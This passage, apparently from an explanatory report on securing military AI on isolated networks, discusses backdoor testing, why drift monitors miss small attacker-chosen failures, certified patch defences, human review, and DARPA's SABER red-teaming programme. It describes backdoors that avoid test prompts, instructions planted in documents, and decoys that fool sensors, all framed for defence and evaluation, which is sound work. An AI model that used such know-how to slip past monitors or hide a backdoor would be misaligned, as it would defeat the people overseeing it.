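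Malware scans don't show how a model behaves, so staff have to test that separately. Suppose they give a model 3,000 realistic prompts and it makes no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors on such prompts were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But the result applies only to prompts like the ones they used, and it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of them.

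Isolation helps with testing in one way, because a test set kept on its own isolated network is hard to read or alter. An enemy who knows the test questions can design a backdoor that they won't trigger, and one who can change the questions can remove the difficult cases. If the armed force trains its own models, staff can also screen the training images with a tool such as AutoDetect.

Once a model is inside the network, a monitoring program can watch for a fall in its performance. The National Academies committee recommended testing these monitors by making a model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and checking that the monitor detects the failure. Monitors are good at catching broad failures but often miss small ones chosen by an attacker. Suppose a detector normally finds 90 per cent of the 500 vehicles that pass a road camera each day. Its daily total varies by chance around 450,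 with a standard deviation of about 7. If a backdoor hides five missile launchers, the average falls by only four or five, which is too little to stand out from the normal daily variation.

### Checking the inputs

A second kind of sensor is the most direct check on a false input. A camera exposed the slow navigation drift, and RAND recommended combining sensors because a pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. An enemy can defeat this check with something that fools both, such as a metal decoy of the right shape.

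Some defences for image classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee. The National Academies committee considered them promising and cited a 2021 paper by Salman and colleagues. In this method, the classifier labels each narrow vertical strip of a picture separately, each label counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. Suppose a picture of a truck is 224 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each pixel (the last ones wrap round to the other side) and each strip 19 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. At worst, all 50 votes switch from "truck" to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 100. If "truck" was more than 100 votes ahead, no patch of that width can change the answer, whatever pattern is on it.

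This guarantee also covers patches that nobody has invented yet, whereas the committee found that most defences work only against the attacks they were built for. But the strips make a classifier slower and usually less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the guarantee doesn't cover a decoy or camouflage over the whole scene.

People can check inputs too. Whether they catch an attack depends on what they look at.

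| What the enemy does | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|
| Puts a pattern on a vehicle to fool a detector | The vehicle, if the reviewer looks at the picture |
| Alters speech so that software mishears it | The real words, if the reviewer listens to the recording |
| Plants an instruction in a document | The instruction, if it is visible and the reviewer opens the document; nothing from reading only the summary |
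| Sets out a good decoy | Often nothing |
| Slightly reduces the figures in a usage record | Nothing without a separate record or a physical count |

Human reviewers do best against tricks aimed only at machines. But they rarely see the inputs a model has discarded, and a successfully hidden vehicle would be among those. One remedy is to check a random sample of the discarded pictures. Suppose a detector misses launchers in 20 pictures a month. If analysts check 1 per cent of the discarded pictures, they have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Checking 5 per cent raises the chance to 64 per cent, but if the model discards 100,000 pictures a month, analysts would have to look at about 170 extra pictures a day.

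There is little evidence on how well human review works. The committee found in 2023 that nobody understood well how attacks on AI affect teams of people and AI. The accounts of the Minab strike suggest that review fails when reviewers have the same outdated information as the software, or too little time to look further. A reviewer needs a source that the model didn't use, such as a shelf count to check a supply forecast or a patrol to check a report about a bridge.

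If the checks fail, an armed force needs a way to work without the AI. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in the mid-2010s, about a decade after dropping it, partly because of worries about attacks on electronic systems. It also helps to keep a copy of important records disconnected from the network. When the NotPetya malware hit Maersk, it wiped nearly every copy of the directory of users and machines that the company's network depended on. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild.

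A fallback is little use against manipulation that nobody notices. Staff know when a system has crashed, but they will keep using a forecast that is 10 per cent too low. They can set a rule in advance, for example to stop using the forecast when it differs from a physical count by more than 5 per cent. They also need to practise the manual method, which takes time away from other training.

### The advice to the Air Force, and what followed

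The National Academies committee doubted that many published attacks would work against the Air Force. It found that research had concentrated on attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that ordinary protections make such access unlikely. But it acknowledged that an attacker could develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one. RAND's test with an attacker who knew nothing about the target supports this, although that attacker could alter image files directly.

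The committee wanted the Air Force to fund research on how much performance a model loses when developers make it resistant to attack. It also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which a force keeps unused until a war so that the enemy can't study how they behave. But operators would have little experience with a reserve model when they came to depend on it.

Its other formal recommendation was to extend zero trust to all Air Force AI systems. Zero trust makes every user, machine and program prove its identity, so an intruder who takes over one computer can't easily reach the rest. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying it only to its general office networks. The committee wrote that zero trust, done properly, covers "much, if not all," of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too generous, since authentication doesn't help an AI system recognise a decoy.

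The Pentagon's zero-trust strategy set fiscal year 2027 as the target for reaching a first level of zero trust across its networks. There seems to be no public account of how many AI systems the Air Force has included, or of how it responded to the committee's other advice. Progress on realistic testing was slow across the Pentagon. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors in March 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI, in which a group plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses, did not exist.

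### SABER

The research agency DARPA runs a programme called SABER to find out which attacks on AI work outside a laboratory. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers in laboratory tests mostly have complete control of the data and full access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), whereas an enemy of an isolated network has neither.

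SABER's red team can combine physical objects, altered inputs, computer intrusion and radio interference. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explained that the team has this range of methods because testers have concentrated on the model, while an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors or data links. The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions flown without direct human control. Such self-driving vehicles could carry supplies or evacuate casualties, so the results should be relevant to logistics as well as navigation.

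DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. If the vehicle normally averages 5 metres per second and an attack cuts this to 3, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2.

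Each exercise has four experiments. The red team must beat its starting score by 20 per cent in the third and aims for 40 per cent in the fourth. In the example, a 20 per cent improvement means raising R to 2.4, which the team could do by slowing the vehicle to 1.75 metres per second or by preparing the original attack in half the time. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more damaging attack, so readers of the eventual results will need the separate figures.

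According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER also covers attacks on the system around a model, such as tampering with the software environment that runs it. An enemy would have to break into an isolated network to tamper with that software, but could change what a vehicle's sensors detect without breaking in. The results will therefore be most useful for judging isolation if DARPA reports the two kinds of attack separately. The same document excludes language models, so SABER won't show whether planted text can mislead an intelligence system or a planning tool.

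The programme had barely started by 2026. The defence company BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the award to 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the planned 24 months began with BAE's award, the vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. No results seem to be public as of late 2026, and some may never be published because the plan treats part of the work as classified.

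### What isolation costs the defender

Updates reach an isolated network late. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to use on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. The Pentagon doesn't seem to publish how long it takes to approve a model or install a security patch on a classified network. The nearest official figure is for the replacement of Anthropic's models. According to Vincent, about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off them by 10 September, six months after the order to replace them.

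If a supplier releases a new model every three months and approval takes six, it will have released two newer ones by the time the military starts using the first. Meanwhile, outsiders can study the public version and publish its weaknesses. Developers have also trained newer models to resist planted instructions, so an older model may be more vulnerable to this attack, which an air gap doesn't stop.

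Isolation also prevents the supplier from seeing how people use the model. When thousands of accounts probe a public chatbot in the same way, the company can spot the pattern, block the accounts and fix the weakness. Anthropic could not see how its model was used on Pentagon networks. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection or a backdoor, and on a classified network the military has to do this itself. Its staff know the missions better than the supplier does, but they see far fewer attacks.

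A bipartisan Senate bill proposed in October would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But a contractor can't report an attack on a network it isn't allowed to see.

Isolation also reduces the number of people who can look for faults. Anyone can test a public model and publish what they find, but only people with security clearances can test the military's version with its real instructions and documents. Their findings may stay classified, which would prevent the supplier and other countries' forces from using them to fix the same fault. Missing information about new attacks is a particular problem for AI, because defences built for known attacks often fail against new ones.

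But slower change can also keep bad updates out. In February 2024, an attacker who had spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer programmer added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A Microsoft engineer discovered it 34 days after release, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. A network that waited two months to install updates would have avoided the backdoor, but one that waited 30 days would not have. Two months would not have been long enough to avoid the malicious SolarWinds updates, which went undiscovered for about nine months.

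The National Academies committee identified a similar trade-off in retraining. Keeping training data away from operational networks blocks several attacks but makes it harder to update a model quickly when conditions change, such as when a new type of vehicle appears. Slower retraining also limits how quickly the enemy can steer the model through what it chooses to display in the field, such as staged vehicles.

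An armed force can get some of the benefits of both speed and delay by installing urgent security patches quickly and holding back new models for longer. Waiting helps most when other people are using the same update and might discover a fault. A model built only for classified networks has no outside users, so a delay adds little safety unless the military's own testers use the time to examine the model.
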